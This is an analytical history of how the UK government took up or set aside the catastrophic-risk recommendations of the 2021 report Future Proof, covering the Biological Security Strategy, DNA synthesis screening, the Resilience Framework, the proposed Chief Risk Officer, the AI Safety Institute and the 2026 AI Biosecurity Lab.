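Under a voluntary system, a company that screens pays for the checks and may lose customers to a cheaper rival that doesn't, so careful companies may themselves want a law that requires every company to screen. Voluntary screening is also weakest against the customers it is meant to stop, because they have good reason to look for the least careful seller.

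There are also serious objections to a British screening law. The large companies in the consortium already screened orders, so a law would have given them more paperwork while doing little about careless sellers abroad. A rule on imports would be difficult to enforce because customs officers cannot tell what a small tube of DNA contains. Screening systems also flag harmless orders, which specialists then have to review. These reviews cost money and delay legitimate research, and the burden falls hardest on small firms. A standard written into law could also go out of date before Parliament found time to update it.

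The objections apply most strongly to a law aimed at British sellers. Research funders could instead require the laboratories they fund to buy only from companies that screen. This would cover purchases from foreign sellers without involving customs, but it would miss private buyers, including the malicious ones who matter most. *Future Proof* did not discuss this option. The government had not made screening compulsory by the end of 2022, and the screening guidance it published in 2024 was voluntary.

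### More research, and more caution

Ord and colleagues argued that governments had no tool against a new disease that was both immediately available, like lockdowns, and highly effective, like vaccines. They wanted more applied research to close this gap, including work on metagenomics. They did not say how much to spend, but pointed to an American proposal for an "Apollo Program for Biodefense", which its sponsors expected to cost about $10 billion a year.

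The government partly adopted this proposal. It had already set the aim of developing vaccines within 100 days in the Integrated Review, and in December 2022 it completed a ten-year partnership with the vaccine company Moderna, covering research and a British factory. The 100-day target came before the researchers' report, so they cannot be credited with it, and the success of Covid-19 vaccines is enough to explain the partnership.

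Ord and colleagues combined the request for money with a warning about gain-of-function research on pathogens. Such work can show how a natural disease might get worse, but a hostile group could misuse the results, and a new pathogen could escape from the laboratory. They recommended "increased caution" before scientists undertake it, but did not propose who should decide or what would count as too dangerous. Nelson and Lewis had been more specific in 2020, when they suggested that their institute develop "no-undercut" rules for funders and journals.

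By the end of 2022 no new rule had followed, but officials had at least begun to discuss the problem openly by including dual-use research in the scope of the consultation they opened that February.

### What the researchers told the 2022 consultation

The Cabinet Office opened the UK Government's *Biological Security Strategy* (2022) call for evidence on 16 February 2022. A year earlier ministers had thought it unwise to commit to a new approach before learning every lesson of the pandemic, but they were now preparing one before the Covid-19 Inquiry had draft terms of reference. The 2018 strategy's definition of biological security, quoted by the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy, had included the "less likely event" of a laboratory escape. Officials now sounded more worried about accidents, writing that accidental release and dual-use research posed "considerable risks"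 and giving the British smallpox and foot-and-mouth escapes as examples.

One question was whether Britain needed a single role or body accountable for "the full range of biological threats". *Future Proof* uses the same phrase in the same context, while the Joint Committee had written of a "full spectrum" of risks. An official could have chosen such an ordinary phrase independently, but it is the best sign that the drafters had read the researchers' proposal.

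CSER's main contribution was a joint submission with BioRISC, a biosecurity group at St Catharine's College, Cambridge, and researchers from three other universities. In *Submission of Evidence to The Cabinet Office Enquiry on The Biological Security*, Hobson, Sundaram and colleagues (2022) cited the Joint Committee and *Future Proof* and supported a national coordinating body. They placed more weight than Ord and colleagues on outside participation, education for scientists, and continuous assessment of new technology. The body would first develop ways to assess a research project's security risks from beginning to end.

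They suggested a body with five parts: a steering committee, a small administration, a group to develop and monitor strategy, expert groups on new technologies, and an office for contact with industry and universities. They gave no budget and left open which department, if any, the body would belong to. The proposed body was closer to a standing forum than to a national institute responsible for defences. They also wanted academics and civil society groups to review progress since 2018, and offered to review the relevant institutions themselves that year.

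Two further submissions involved CSER's Clarissa Rios Rojas. In *Synthetic Biology Policy Recommendations*, Rios Rojas, Petrovan and Sutherland advised the government to work out which existing laws covered engineered organisms before writing new ones. They wanted funders to require containment plans in grant applications, and officials to have a plan ready for an accidental release. They also recommended involving the public early, to avoid the distrust that had met genetically modified crops. *Submission of Evidence for the UK's Biological Security Strategy* (Zulkefli, Tan and colleagues, 2022) covered the growing amount of science done outside traditional research institutions.

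CLTR also answered the call and joined later roundtables, according to *Response to the UK Government's refreshed Biological Security Strategy (BSS)* by Rose, Nelson and colleagues. Neither CLTR nor FHI appears to have published a submission, so their earlier writing is the best guide to their position. The two organisations are unlikely to have given officials conflicting advice, because Nelson sat on CLTR's board and co-led FHI's biosecurity group when she contributed to *Future Proof*.

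### The case against a new body

The UK Government received 61 responses on behalf of 118 people and organisations, according to its summary of replies on the *Biological Security Strategy*, published in June 2022. Of these, 31% supported a single role or body and 54% did not answer the question. About two-thirds of those who answered were therefore in favour, though people with strong views were probably more likely to reply. If officials based the percentages on submissions, 31% was about 19, so a few from one network of researchers would have made a noticeable difference.

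Supporters thought a single body would improve coordination. The Royal Society of Biology wrote that such a body could provide a clear line of reporting. Critics feared more bureaucracy, too much attention to one kind of risk, and the dilution of expertise. They preferred to strengthen existing systems and improve oversight across departments.

The worry about bureaucracy is unconvincing for a body of a dozen people, but the worry about expertise is reasonable. Britain had few biosecurity specialists, as Ord and colleagues themselves complained, and a new centre would have recruited them from the departments and agencies that needed them. The government had also just replaced Public Health England, so another reorganisation would have distracted many of the same people.

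A different objection follows from the 2021 report of the House of Lords committee on risk planning. The committee wanted the government to move from planning for separate risks to building general resilience, since nobody can predict which disaster will come next. A centre for biological threats alone would go against that advice. But general resilience, such as better hospitals and stockpiles, helps after an outbreak and does little to prevent an engineered pandemic. Prevention requires laboratory oversight and weapons diplomacy, which need people who know the subject.

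The Cabinet Office had asked about a "role or body", and a role may have been the better choice. The Joint Committee's main finding was that nobody was leading. A senior minister with a small team in the Cabinet Office could have led without taking specialists away from their departments, and would have had more power over other ministers than any institute alongside government.

Officials had not chosen between these options by the end of 2022. They had promised the new strategy for that autumn, when Britain had three prime ministers in under two months, but did not publish it until 12 June 2023.

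## From resilience strategy to Resilience Framework, July 2021 to December 2022

In March 2021 the government promised a national resilience strategy that would cover "low-probability, catastrophic-impact events". This was the researchers' best opportunity, because the strategy would decide how officials assessed the worst risks and who was responsible for them. The Cabinet Office published it 21 months later, on 19 December 2022, as the Resilience Framework. It included a new directorate and a new committee of ministers, but no Chief Risk Officer.

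### Mordaunt's call for evidence

The Cabinet Office opened a call for evidence on 13 July 2021, six weeks after *Future Proof* came out, and closed it on 27 September. The minister responsible was Penny Mordaunt, the Paymaster General. In her foreword to the Cabinet Office's *The National Resilience Strategy* (2021), she wrote that the pandemic had challenged everyone to ask whether existing preparations were enough, and that the country had to anticipate threats from "rapid technological advances, antimicrobial resistance and biodiversity loss".

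Mordaunt was more direct in a remark that Ord, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Mercer later quoted, saying that the government needed to "follow and understand" the work of bodies like the "Oxford Institute on the Future of Humanity", meaning FHI. She wanted to know more about humanity's prospects against AI, hostile acts and natural disasters on a new scale, and thought the country would become less safe without a "fundamental step change".

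Her officials were more cautious. They described catastrophic risks as very unlikely events with effects so wide that each needed its own planning, and gave AI as an example, alongside chemical, biological and nuclear dangers and widespread power cuts. They wanted a "more effective system" for handling these risks, with enough oversight to ensure that someone had planned for them, which was much the same as what the researchers had been asking for.

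Two paragraphs later, officials discussed "existential risks", such as a large meteor strike. They thought such events so unlikely that it "may not be practicable" for the government to plan for them. They said outside organisations could watch these risks and report any change in their likelihood, and named FHI and the "Centre for Existential Risk", meaning CSER.

The example of a meteor strike suited the argument that existential risks are too improbable to plan for, but it was about the least worrying item on the researchers' own list. Ord had put the chance of an existential catastrophe from an asteroid at about one in a million over the next century, against one in ten for AI. The researchers also counted AI and engineered pandemics as existential risks. Officials could agree to plan for AI as a catastrophic risk, which might mean a failure that caused widespread damage in Britain, without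 taking any view on whether it could end humanity.

The role they gave to the two research centres was also odd. Neither had any official duty to monitor risks, and officials did not say whom the centres should tell if a risk's likelihood changed, or what would happen then. FHI, one of the two named monitors, closed less than three years later.

### CSER's reply

Eight CSER researchers replied on the last day of the consultation. In *Reconfiguring Resilience for Existential Risk*, Maas, Cooke and colleagues (2021) praised the government for treating catastrophic risks as a separate category, but called its position on existential risks untenable for three reasons.

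The first argument used the officials' own example, asteroid strikes. NASA and the European Space Agency run planetary defence programmes even though a large strike is very unlikely, and the UK Space Agency could work with them. This is the most effective of the three arguments because it shows that a tiny probability does not by itself make planning impracticable. Cost also matters, and joining an existing programme costs little.

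They then argued that other risks are much more likely than a meteor strike. They cited a model in which the yearly chance of nuclear war could be as high as 1.17%, which adds up to nearly 60% over the lifetime of a child born in 2021. The arithmetic is right for a life of almost 80 years, but 1.17% is the top of a range. At 0.5% a year, the lifetime chance would be about 32%. The model also covers all nuclear wars, many of which would kill far less than a tenth of humanity. The figure is a good reason to plan for nuclear war, but a much weaker reason to call existential catastrophe likely.

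Their third reason was that some dangers combine probable harm with a small chance of something far worse. Climate change will do damage on almost any path, and some research had found a 10% chance of warming above 6°C by 2100 if greenhouse gases reached 700 parts per million. They wrote that a government that plans only for the middle of the range is "betting on the best case".

They concluded from this that officials should ask how exposed the country was, as well as how probable each disaster was. They wanted the government to add definitions of global catastrophic and existential risk to its glossary, where the entry for catastrophic risk included severe flooding. They also asked what kind of monitoring officials expected from CSER and how the government would respond to a warning, implying that nobody had worked this out.

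Many of their detailed requests came straight from CLTR's report *Future Proof*, which two of the eight, Whittlestone and Belfield, had helped to write. These included a single body for biological threats, a permanent red team, £35 million a year of free computing for researchers, and a ban on AI in nuclear command systems. The agreement between CSER's reply and CLTR's report was therefore much less independent than it would have appeared to officials who saw them as the work of two separate organisations.

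The reply also contained new material, most of it on AI in critical infrastructure such as power and water. Maas and colleagues wanted developers to be able to prove their claims about safety, using outside audits, rewards for people who find faults, and shared records of accidents. They warned that an automatic safety system can make matters worse if the staff trust it too much. They also predicted what would happen if the government did not build its own means of tracking AI:

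- Companies would take advantage of the gap to deploy systems that nobody was measuring.
- The public would suffer harms that ministers had no tools to deal with.
- Surprised policymakers would write hurried and badly informed laws.
- Industry would pay for measurement schemes that suited its own interests.

CSER went further than CLTR on democracy. It recommended citizens' assemblies on which risks the public was willing to accept, and warned against giving ministers more emergency powers without stronger parliamentary oversight. Three months later, Cremer and Kemp accused the field of wanting to decide such questions for everyone else. The accusation fits this submission less well than *Future Proof*, which included little about the public's role.

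### What officials heard

The Cabinet Office received 385 responses and also consulted more than 1,000 people at events. Its *Public Response to Resilience Strategy* (2021), published that December, reported that 82% of those who used the online form thought the government could do more to assess risk. Of those who answered whether responsibilities were in the right places, 47% said yes and 53% said no. CSER had said yes, mainly because it thought central government should take charge of monitoring AI.

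The summary does not mention catastrophic or existential risk, or AI. It covers what most respondents wanted, which was better information, clearer roles for local responders and a larger part for volunteers. This is unsurprising, because 95 of the organisations that replied had legal duties in emergencies, and their daily concerns are floods, fires and power cuts. Officials had asked about extreme events for which there is little or no data, but the summary left out the answers.

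The government promised to publish the strategy in spring 2022, together with a review of the Civil Contingencies Act, the law that sets out who must prepare for emergencies. It published the review on 1 April 2022 without the strategy.

### The Lords inquiry

The House of Lords set up its Risk Assessment and Risk Planning Committee in October 2020. The committee took 99 written submissions, heard 85 witnesses and reported on 3 December 2021. After Hargreaves told members that the NSRA was not a scriptwriting meeting for a disaster film, the committee invited the novelists Robert Harris, Adrian Tchaikovsky and Peter F. Hamilton.

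Three of the committee's twelve members, Lord Rees, Lord Browne and Lord Triesman, publicly declared ties to CSER, the last two as visiting researchers. Piers Millett and Cassidy Nelson of FHI and Simon Beard of CSER gave oral evidence, as did Sir Oliver Letwin and Lord Harris, who both endorsed *Future Proof*. None of this was improper, but the committee's agreement with the researchers counts for less than agreement from people unconnected to them would.

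According to the House of Lords committee, the main problem was that the system gave nobody a reason to prepare. Professor Sir David Spiegelhalter, a statistician, and Dr Alexandra Freeman explained in written evidence that any one disaster is unlikely to happen during a government's term, so ministers who prepare for it will probably see no benefit, and voters may think they wasted money. A disaster with a 1% chance each year has only about a 5% chance of happening in a five-year parliament. But there were about 130 risks on the list, and in 2018 the government itself had expected at least one major hazard in every five-year period, so ministers could be fairly sure of facing some disaster.

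Members concluded from this that the government should build general resilience and rely less on forecasting separate risks, and that somebody outside the ministerial cycle had to keep up the pressure. They considered a minister for resilience but rejected the idea, largely on the advice of Letwin, a former Cabinet minister. He told them that such a minister would be "starved of funds" and too junior to take on the Chancellor and the prime minister.

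The committee therefore recommended an Office for Preparedness and Resilience, outside any department and led by a Government Chief Risk Officer. It would set standards, audit departments against them, commission research and keep a library of lessons from past emergencies. Ministers would sign off its yearly audits and lay them before Parliament, where a new joint committee of MPs and peers would study them.

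The Lords' proposal was close to Ord's plan, but it gave one office two jobs that Ord had separated. In his plan, a Chief Risk Officer would oversee departments, and an institute would audit the whole system, including the officer. The Lords' version is simpler and puts the officer outside the Cabinet Office, where Ord's would probably have started. But only Parliament would then check the Chief Risk Officer, and the committee itself described Parliament as too passive in scrutinising risk plans.

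The members also wanted spending to reflect risk. They cited research that put the benefits of reducing disaster risk at about four times the cost, and recommended a spending target for resilience based on the capabilities the new office thought necessary. Sir John Beddington, a former Government Chief Scientific Adviser, suggested linking funds to each risk's position on the official grid. The committee was wise not to adopt his proposal, because any mistake in scoring the risks, including the one about coronaviruses, would have affected the budget.

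On the NSRA itself, their advice overlapped heavily with the researchers':

- Officials should look five years ahead instead of two, and add a 15-year assessment for chronic, unlikely or very serious risks.
- They should score vulnerability as well as likelihood.
- They should write several scenarios for a risk that could take several forms.
- They should publish the "Official-Sensitive" version unless that would directly endanger national security.

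The last request arose because the committee had read that version in June 2021 and thought that much of it did not need to be secret.

The inquiry held sessions on AI and biosecurity, but none of its recommendations concerned AI specifically. The committee asked the government to renew the 2018 biosecurity strategy and actually carry it out. The emphasis on general resilience had drawn attention away from the specific dangers that most worried FHI and CSER.

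### The joint paper of February 2022

Two months after the Lords reported, Ord wrote a short paper with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Angus Mercer, the heads of CSER and CLTR. They used the committee's findings to press the government before it finished the strategy. They proposed that Britain reform its own system first and then persuade other countries to copy it.

The domestic step consisted of a longer NSRA horizon, the three lines of defence, and better preparation for particular extreme risks, including a National Centre for Biosecurity and more AI expertise in government. Their annex repeated the case *Future Proof* had made for the three lines and added that the lack of one accountable person could cause dangerous delay in the first days of a crisis.

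They also tried to calm the fear that a Chief Risk Officer would take over departments' work, comparing the officer to a conductor, who does not also play the solo. By this time they were asking for a role "akin to" a Chief Risk Officer, which left ministers free to choose another title. They reported that Whitehall was already exploring the three lines, but gave no source.

Like *Future Proof*, the joint paper gave a kinder account of the government's position than the original. It quoted the officials' wish for a more effective system but left out the passage, two paragraphs later, where they doubted that planning for existential risks was practicable. Ó hÉigeartaigh had signed CSER's criticism of that passage five months earlier, so the omission was presumably tactical. The paper described the promised strategy as a chance to finish something ministers had already started, which was probably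 more likely to persuade them than a list of their mistakes.

### The official reply of March 2022

The government responded to the Lords report on 17 March 2022, three weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Ministers agreed with the "spirit" of the report and recognised the importance of its findings in the Cabinet Office's *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2022). The Cabinet Office presented the response partly as an account of improvements already under way.

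One clear gain was that the government accepted the principle of a business forum, according to *Business to participate in preparing for extreme risks* (2022), published by Airmic, an association of risk managers. Trade and professional bodies would meet there before and after each NSRA, or twice a year. CSIC, a Cambridge engineering centre, called the whole reply "very positive", though Lord Mair, a Cambridge engineer, had sat on the committee.

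Ministers' agreement in spirit committed them to none of the harder proposals, and they did not create the office or the post of Chief Risk Officer. But the idea persisted. The Commons Public Accounts Committee also wanted strong central leadership on risks that cross departments. In its blog post *Should the UK have a Chief Risk Officer?* (20 April 2022), the Government Actuary's Department noted that there had been "several calls recently" for the appointment.

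### What the Framework contained

The government published the Resilience Framework on 19 December 2022, at least six months late. It set out plans up to 2030, and most of its changes to central government were about who would be in charge.

A minister explained the new structure in a Lords debate on 12 January 2023, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report)* (2023). The government had appointed a Head of Resilience and divided the Cabinet Office's work between a Resilience Directorate and a separate unit for COBRA, the committee that runs the response to national emergencies. The split dealt with a problem the Lords had described, in which crises took up time that officials should have spent preparing for the next one.

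Under the Framework, ministers would discuss resilience in a new sub-committee of the National Security Council, and the government would make a yearly statement on the subject to Parliament. In its *Response to the UK Government's National Resilience Framework*, published two days later, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience also welcomed a revived programme of national exercises, a new National Resilience Academy, and a promise that every risk, including complex and catastrophic ones, would have a clear owner. Officials had overhauled the National Security Risk Assessment, extending its horizon from two years to five for some risks.

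| Proposal | Who had asked for it | The government's position in December 2022 | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three lines of defence and a Chief Risk Officer | *Future Proof*; the Lords wanted the officer | Head of Resilience inside the Cabinet Office | Not adopted |
| A longer NSRA horizon | Hilton, the joint paper, the Lords | Five years for some risks | Partly adopted |
| A clear owner for every risk | *Future Proof* | Promised, including for catastrophic risks | Adopted |
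| Yearly reporting to Parliament | *Future Proof*, the Lords | A yearly statement, with no new law or committee | Partly adopted |
| A ministerial committee on resilience | The Lords | Sub-committee of the National Security Council | Adopted |
| A spending target for resilience | The Lords | Tracking of what departments spend | Not adopted |

*Future Proof* had combined a better NSRA, the three lines of defence and the Chief Risk Officer in a single recommendation. Officials adopted it only in part, improving the NSRA and leaving out the rest.

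The longer horizon only restored, for some risks, the five years that officials had used for domestic emergencies before 2019, so it was less of an advance than it looked. It makes little difference for steady risks, because their chances all rise in step when officials look further ahead. It matters for risks that are growing, or that a new technology will create in three or four years.

### Why there was no Chief Risk Officer

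Cost is unlikely to explain it. Ord had estimated that the officer and a staff of ten would cost about £1 million a year, and the government was creating a directorate anyway.

The more likely reason is that ministers wanted to keep the system in which each department prepares for emergencies in its own subject, which they had defended in their March 2021 reply on biosecurity. In the call for evidence, officials restated the general principle that responsibility should lie at the lowest suitable level, with coordination above it. In the January 2023 debate, the minister spoke of working closely with departments that had "sectoral responsibilities". A Head of Resilience fits this system because the job is to coordinate. A Chief Risk Officer of the kind Ord wanted could assign a risk to a secretary of state and then judge the plan, which would give an official power over ministers.

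There is a reasonable case for the choice. An official at the centre of the Cabinet Office sees the intelligence, attends the meetings and can call a permanent secretary the same day. The head of an outside body would have more freedom to criticise but might learn of a problem too late to help. Ministers had also just spent two years having to make decisions quickly, and few would have wanted another body to consult.

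But the government had chosen the kind of solution the Lords had found inadequate. Letwin's objection to a minister for resilience applies even more to an official, who has even less chance of getting money from the Treasury. The sub-committee could partly make up for this if senior ministers attended. But ministers had let its predecessor lapse, and no law or outside body had stopped them.

### CLTR's six criticisms

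CLTR called the Framework a "welcome first step" and then listed six areas where it wanted more.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) complained mainly that the same parts of government still owned risks, oversaw them and checked the results. It accepted that the Head of Resilience might become something like a Chief Risk Officer, if the post had real oversight powers. The Head would report both to the chair of the sub-committee, ideally the prime minister, and to the chair of an independent resilience institute. CLTR cited the Climate Change Committee, a statutory body that advises the government on climate policy and reports to Parliament, as a model for the institute.

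The Climate Change Committee was a shrewd choice of model, since ministers could not call it untried. But the law sets limits on the country's emissions, which gives the committee something definite to measure, and resilience has no equivalent number. An institute would need agreed standards before it could report that a department had fallen short. The Lords' proposal was better developed on this point, since it had the new office set them.

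CLTR's second point was that the government had mentioned vulnerability without explaining how officials would assess it, and had promised "concentrated investment" in gaps without saying when the money would come or from where. The criticism about money seems right. The government had accepted that prevention is cheaper than response and agreed to track resilience spending. Tracking would at least show Parliament how much was being spent, but it would not itself fund anything, such as stockpiles.

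The third criticism was about the time horizon, which CLTR wanted to be 15 to 25 years for chronic catastrophic and existential risks. The researchers' objection to the two-year horizon also applied to a five-year one. If a new technology will become dangerous in six years and protection takes a decade to build, an official who looks five years ahead will start too late.

Hargreaves's argument to the Lords that planners need precision still had some force, because a local fire service can do little with a guess about 2045. But a single time horizon cannot suit both a fire service and a minister deciding on research budgets. CLTR partly recognised this when it suggested that extreme risks might need a separate register, which is probably better than extending the NSRA.

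CLTR also wanted AI, climate change and biosecurity to feature more prominently, as the Cabinet Office had seemed to intend in 2021. This is its least persuasive complaint, because officials had said from the start that the strategy would sit alongside separate strategies for individual risks. By December 2022 the government had one for AI and was writing another for biological security. The Lords had also advised the government to concentrate on general resilience. But the AI strategy's promises on long-term AI risk had produced almost nothing in public, so leaving the subject to that strategy meant that nobody was visibly working on it.

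CLTR's two remaining points were broader. It thought a resilient country should adapt and improve after a shock, or "bounce forward", and it wanted officials to constantly review the list of risks so that they would notice when one danger made another worse. It also asked Britain to press for a permanent international forum on extreme global risks, a smaller version of the treaty proposed in *Future Proof*. The government could have had some influence over whether such a forum was created, but this was a lot to expect from a document about British emergency planning.

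Peers were still dissatisfied when they debated the Lords report in January 2023, more than a year after its publication. According to Parallel Parliament, the debate opened with a comparison of the official estimate of up to 100 deaths from an emerging disease and the roughly 211,000 deaths from Covid-19. The minister agreed that extreme risks were serious, giving the failure of the Gulf Stream as an example, but said it was "not possible to plan for everything".

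### Who can claim the credit

The day before the government published the Framework, the Commons Foreign Affairs Committee issued its report on updating the Integrated Review, which cited evidence that CLTR had submitted that autumn. MPs were clearly reading the think tank's work, but the report came out too late to affect the Framework and concerned a different policy.

The call for evidence connects the researchers to resilience policy more directly than any other official text from these years. Officials named FHI and CSER in it, and a minister publicly told her colleagues to follow FHI's work. The people drafting the strategy therefore knew of the researchers, who may well have influenced the inclusion of AI among the catastrophic risks. On existential risk, though, officials mentioned the two centres to explain why the government itself might do nothing.

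The researchers plausibly influenced the decision to lengthen the NSRA's horizon, but others may have too. Hilton and his colleagues criticised the two-year limit in 2020. By July 2021 officials were already reviewing the time horizon with the Royal Academy of Engineering, and in December the Lords proposed five years. The researchers had asked for a horizon "well beyond two years" without giving a figure. Officials chose five years, which they had also used before 2019.

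The Lords can claim credit for the sub-committee, which they had asked for by name. The Head of Resilience seems to be the government's own response to a general demand for someone to be in charge, which many people besides the researchers were making. Ministers left out the proposal that was most distinctively the researchers' own, a Chief Risk Officer within three separate lines of defence.

The researchers' strongest claim to influence is indirect. Hilton had worked with Lord Rees on the campaign to set up the Lords committee, and its report then gave ministers a cross-party case for reform that no think tank could have supplied. But the committee did not credit the researchers with its best-known recommendation. In explaining why it wanted an independent office, it quoted Spiegelhalter, Letwin, the chairman of the Nuclear Industry Association and the vice-chair of the National Preparedness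 Commission. Hilton, Baylon and Ord had all proposed versions of the idea to Parliament or in print before the committee reported, so its members could easily have taken the title of Chief Risk Officer from them, or from almost any large bank.

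## Proposals taken up after 2022

At the end of 2022 the government had partly adopted eight of the 19 recommendations in *Future Proof* and fully adopted none. By late October 2026 it had fully adopted four and partly adopted eleven. All the progress was on recommendations about biosecurity, AI or research. The status of the six recommendations on risk management, which the researchers had worked out in the most detail, had not changed since 2022.

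| Recommendation | End of 2022 | October 2026 | What the government had done |
|---|---|---|---|
| One body for all biological threats | Not adopted | Partly adopted | Put a minister in charge, with no single body |
| Prize for clinical metagenomics | Not adopted | Partly adopted | Expanded an NHS programme without a prize |
| Biosecurity Leadership Council and liaison officer | Not adopted | Partly adopted | Set up a council with a narrower job |
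| Screening of DNA orders | Not adopted | Partly adopted | Issued voluntary guidance |
| Tracking of progress in AI | Partly adopted | Adopted | Founded the AI Safety Institute |
| More AI experts in government | Not adopted | Partly adopted | Hired specialists, mainly at the institute |
| No AI in nuclear command systems | Partly adopted | Partly adopted | Repeated its promise of 2022 |
| Stress-testing of computer and AI systems | Partly adopted | Partly adopted | Wrote rules for military AI |
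| New definition of autonomous weapons | Not adopted | Not adopted | Declined to adopt one |
| Better NSRA, three lines of defence, Chief Risk Officer | Partly adopted | Partly adopted | Improved the assessment only |
| Leadership on extreme risks abroad | Partly adopted | Partly adopted | Held an AI summit and backed a pandemic treaty |
| Standing red team | Not adopted | Not adopted | Ran more exercises |
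| Lower discount rate | Not adopted | Not adopted | Kept 3.5% |
| Defence Software Safety Authority | Not adopted | Not adopted | Relied on existing regulators |
| Study of the electricity grid | Partly adopted | Partly adopted | Set a restoration standard and rehearsed a blackout |
| Free computing for researchers | Not adopted | Adopted | Built the AI Research Resource |
| AI safety research | Partly adopted | Adopted | Funded work on alignment |
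| Biosecurity research | Partly adopted | Adopted | Announced an AI Biosecurity Lab and other funding |
| Long-term forecasting and planning | Not adopted | Partly adopted | Paid for research on economic risks and began to assess chronic ones |

### The Biological Security Strategy

The government published its new Biological Security Strategy on 12 June 2023. Its scope addressed the researchers' main complaint, that officials prepared for natural disease but neglected accidents and attacks. In a December 2023 update on the Resilience Framework, the government described the aim as protection from significant biological risks "regardless of how they occur" (UK Government, 2023).

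In the strategy, the UK Government promised a real-time "Biothreats Radar", regular exercises, a leadership council, and a dedicated minister who would report to Parliament. Officials had asked in 2022 whether one role or body should be accountable for every biological threat, and the minister was the government's answer. A minister probably had more influence over other departments than the National Centre for Biosecurity proposed by Ord and colleagues would have had. But the job went to senior Cabinet Office ministers with many other responsibilities, and it did not come with the permanent experts who were meant to keep working at the centre after politicians lost interest.

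In June 2025 ministers announced £1 billion for a network of National Biosecurity Centres, a name close to the one in *Future Proof*. The centres are laboratories, including the animal health site at Weybridge in Surrey, that improve the country's ability to identify and study dangerous diseases. They were not given the task of leading policy on biological weapons, which *Future Proof* had listed first.

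The Cabinet Office has reported on the strategy every year, which it did not do for the 2018 strategy. In July 2026 the UK Government published its latest progress report, with targets for the next twelve months and a new approach to biosurveillance, the continuous search for signs of an outbreak.

Clinical metagenomics also advanced without the proposed £3 million prize. In late 2024 ministers announced that the programme at Guy's and St Thomas' hospitals, which had begun as a pilot for intensive care patients, would expand to as many as 30 NHS sites in partnership with the British sequencing company Oxford Nanopore. This was much closer to what the researchers wanted than a software prize would have been. The most direct cause was the pilot, which had shown that doctors could get results quickly enough to change a patient's treatment.

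### What became of the Biosecurity Leadership Council

The Biosecurity Leadership Council is the clearest case of the government using a name from *Future Proof*. *Future Proof* proposed a body to develop biosecurity policy, make sure the field had enough money and expertise, and bring biologists together with the security services. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology set up the council in 2023 with a smaller job, according to its page *UK Biosecurity Leadership Council*. The council advised on emerging risks and on responsible behaviour in engineering biology, the design of new or altered living things. It had no say over budgets.

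The science minister chaired the council. Nine of the other 19 members came from companies or their trade association, and none from the police or the intelligence agencies. The government doesn't appear to have appointed the liaison officer who was supposed to connect those agencies with the laboratories. Nelson and colleagues had suggested in 2019 that an official and an outsider share the chair, which would have made it easier for the council to raise subjects a minister did not want to discuss.

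Three of the council's members came from the researchers' circle: Cassidy Nelson of CLTR and Piers Millett, who both co-wrote *Future Proof*, and Lalitha Sundaram of CSER. They had a real chance to affect policy, because the council's first task, according to the UK Government's announcement of its first meeting, was to support work on governing DNA-based technology. Guidance on DNA screening followed about a year later, by which time Millett ran an international organisation that develops screening tools.

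On 9 January 2025, when the council was little more than a year old, DSIT renamed it the Engineering Biology Responsible Innovation Advisory Panel. The new name dropped the word "biosecurity", though the panel may still discuss the subject. It described the council's work more accurately, since DSIT had always presented the council as part of its plan to grow the engineering biology industry.

### Will DNA screening become compulsory?

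The government published its screening guidance in October 2024. It asked companies that make synthetic DNA to check both the sequence a customer orders and the customer's reasons for wanting it, and asked laboratories to buy from companies that do so. No company had to comply, so the guidance fell short of the full coverage that Ord and colleagues had wanted.

By August 2026 ministers were considering a law, Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the discussions. The Straits Times ran the report as *Britain plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons*. One option was to amend existing legislation to require laboratories to verify that their customers were legitimate and report suspicious orders to the authorities. A government spokesperson didn't confirm the plan but said "we are not standing still".

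The reason for acting had changed since 2021, when Ord and colleagues argued that DNA machines would let more people make dangerous pathogens and hardly mentioned AI in that context. In 2026 officials worried that somebody could use an AI model to design a harmful sequence and then order it. Scientists had recently used AI to create new kinds of virus, according to press coverage cited in the same article. If a law follows, progress in AI will be the immediate cause, though the researchers had asked for much the same measure five years earlier.

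The objection that a British law can't reach foreign sellers still holds, as Bloomberg's reporters noted, but American policy may weaken it. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argued that if the United States made screening a condition of selling there, companies elsewhere might adopt it without a treaty. A firm with American customers would probably find it simpler to check every order than to run two systems. Hopkins listed gridlock in Congress among the obstacles to passing such a requirement. The requirement would also miss sellers who don't need the American market, and a determined attacker would seek them out.

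She also recommended aligning the rules with international standards. Britain could do the same, which would partly address the concern that a standard written into an Act of Parliament would soon be out of date.

### The AI Biosecurity Lab

On 24 October 2026 the government announced the AI Biosecurity Lab, a new organisation to use AI against biological threats. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) described backing of up to £300 million, with £100 million from the government and up to £100 million each from OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies would provide computing, credits for using their models, access to their most capable systems and technical support. The lab would be an independent non-profit and would first work on detecting outbreaks earlier and developing vaccines and treatments faster.

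The lab is part of the National AI Biosecurity Initiative, which has £165 million of public money, according to WAM's *UK to invest £100 mn in 'world first' AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026). Of this, £100 million is for the lab and £65 million is for biosurveillance and medical countermeasures against priority pathogens.

The lab goes a long way towards meeting the recommendation on applied research, which called for the same kind of fast, effective defences. The government had only just announced it, though, and the lab has less than £300 million to spend. Two-thirds of that total is an upper limit on services, such as access to models, whose value the companies set themselves. Providing this access costs them less than the list price, and the lab can't use it to pay staff such as virologists.

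The lab's independence also deserves scrutiny. Its staff depend for their main tools on OpenAI and Anthropic, which are among the companies whose products have raised the fear of AI-assisted weapons, and they may find it awkward to criticise either one. The lab has good reason to use these companies' models, because it needs the best ones and only a few companies have them. Two months earlier, ministers had been considering a related question, whether to intervene in partnerships between AI firms and institutions that hold large collections of genetic data.

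### Testing advanced AI

In 2021 Ord and colleagues asked for £600,000 a year to track progress in AI. In April 2023 ministers announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute that November, when Rishi Sunak's government hosted the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park.

The institute measures what the most capable models can do, including whether they could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer system. It has tested some models before their release. This work goes well beyond the proposal, which was mainly about metrics and outside research. In February 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would concentrate on crime and national security rather than bias or freedom of speech. The change disappointed people who cared most about discrimination, but it brought the institute's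 remit closer to what had worried FHI and CSER.

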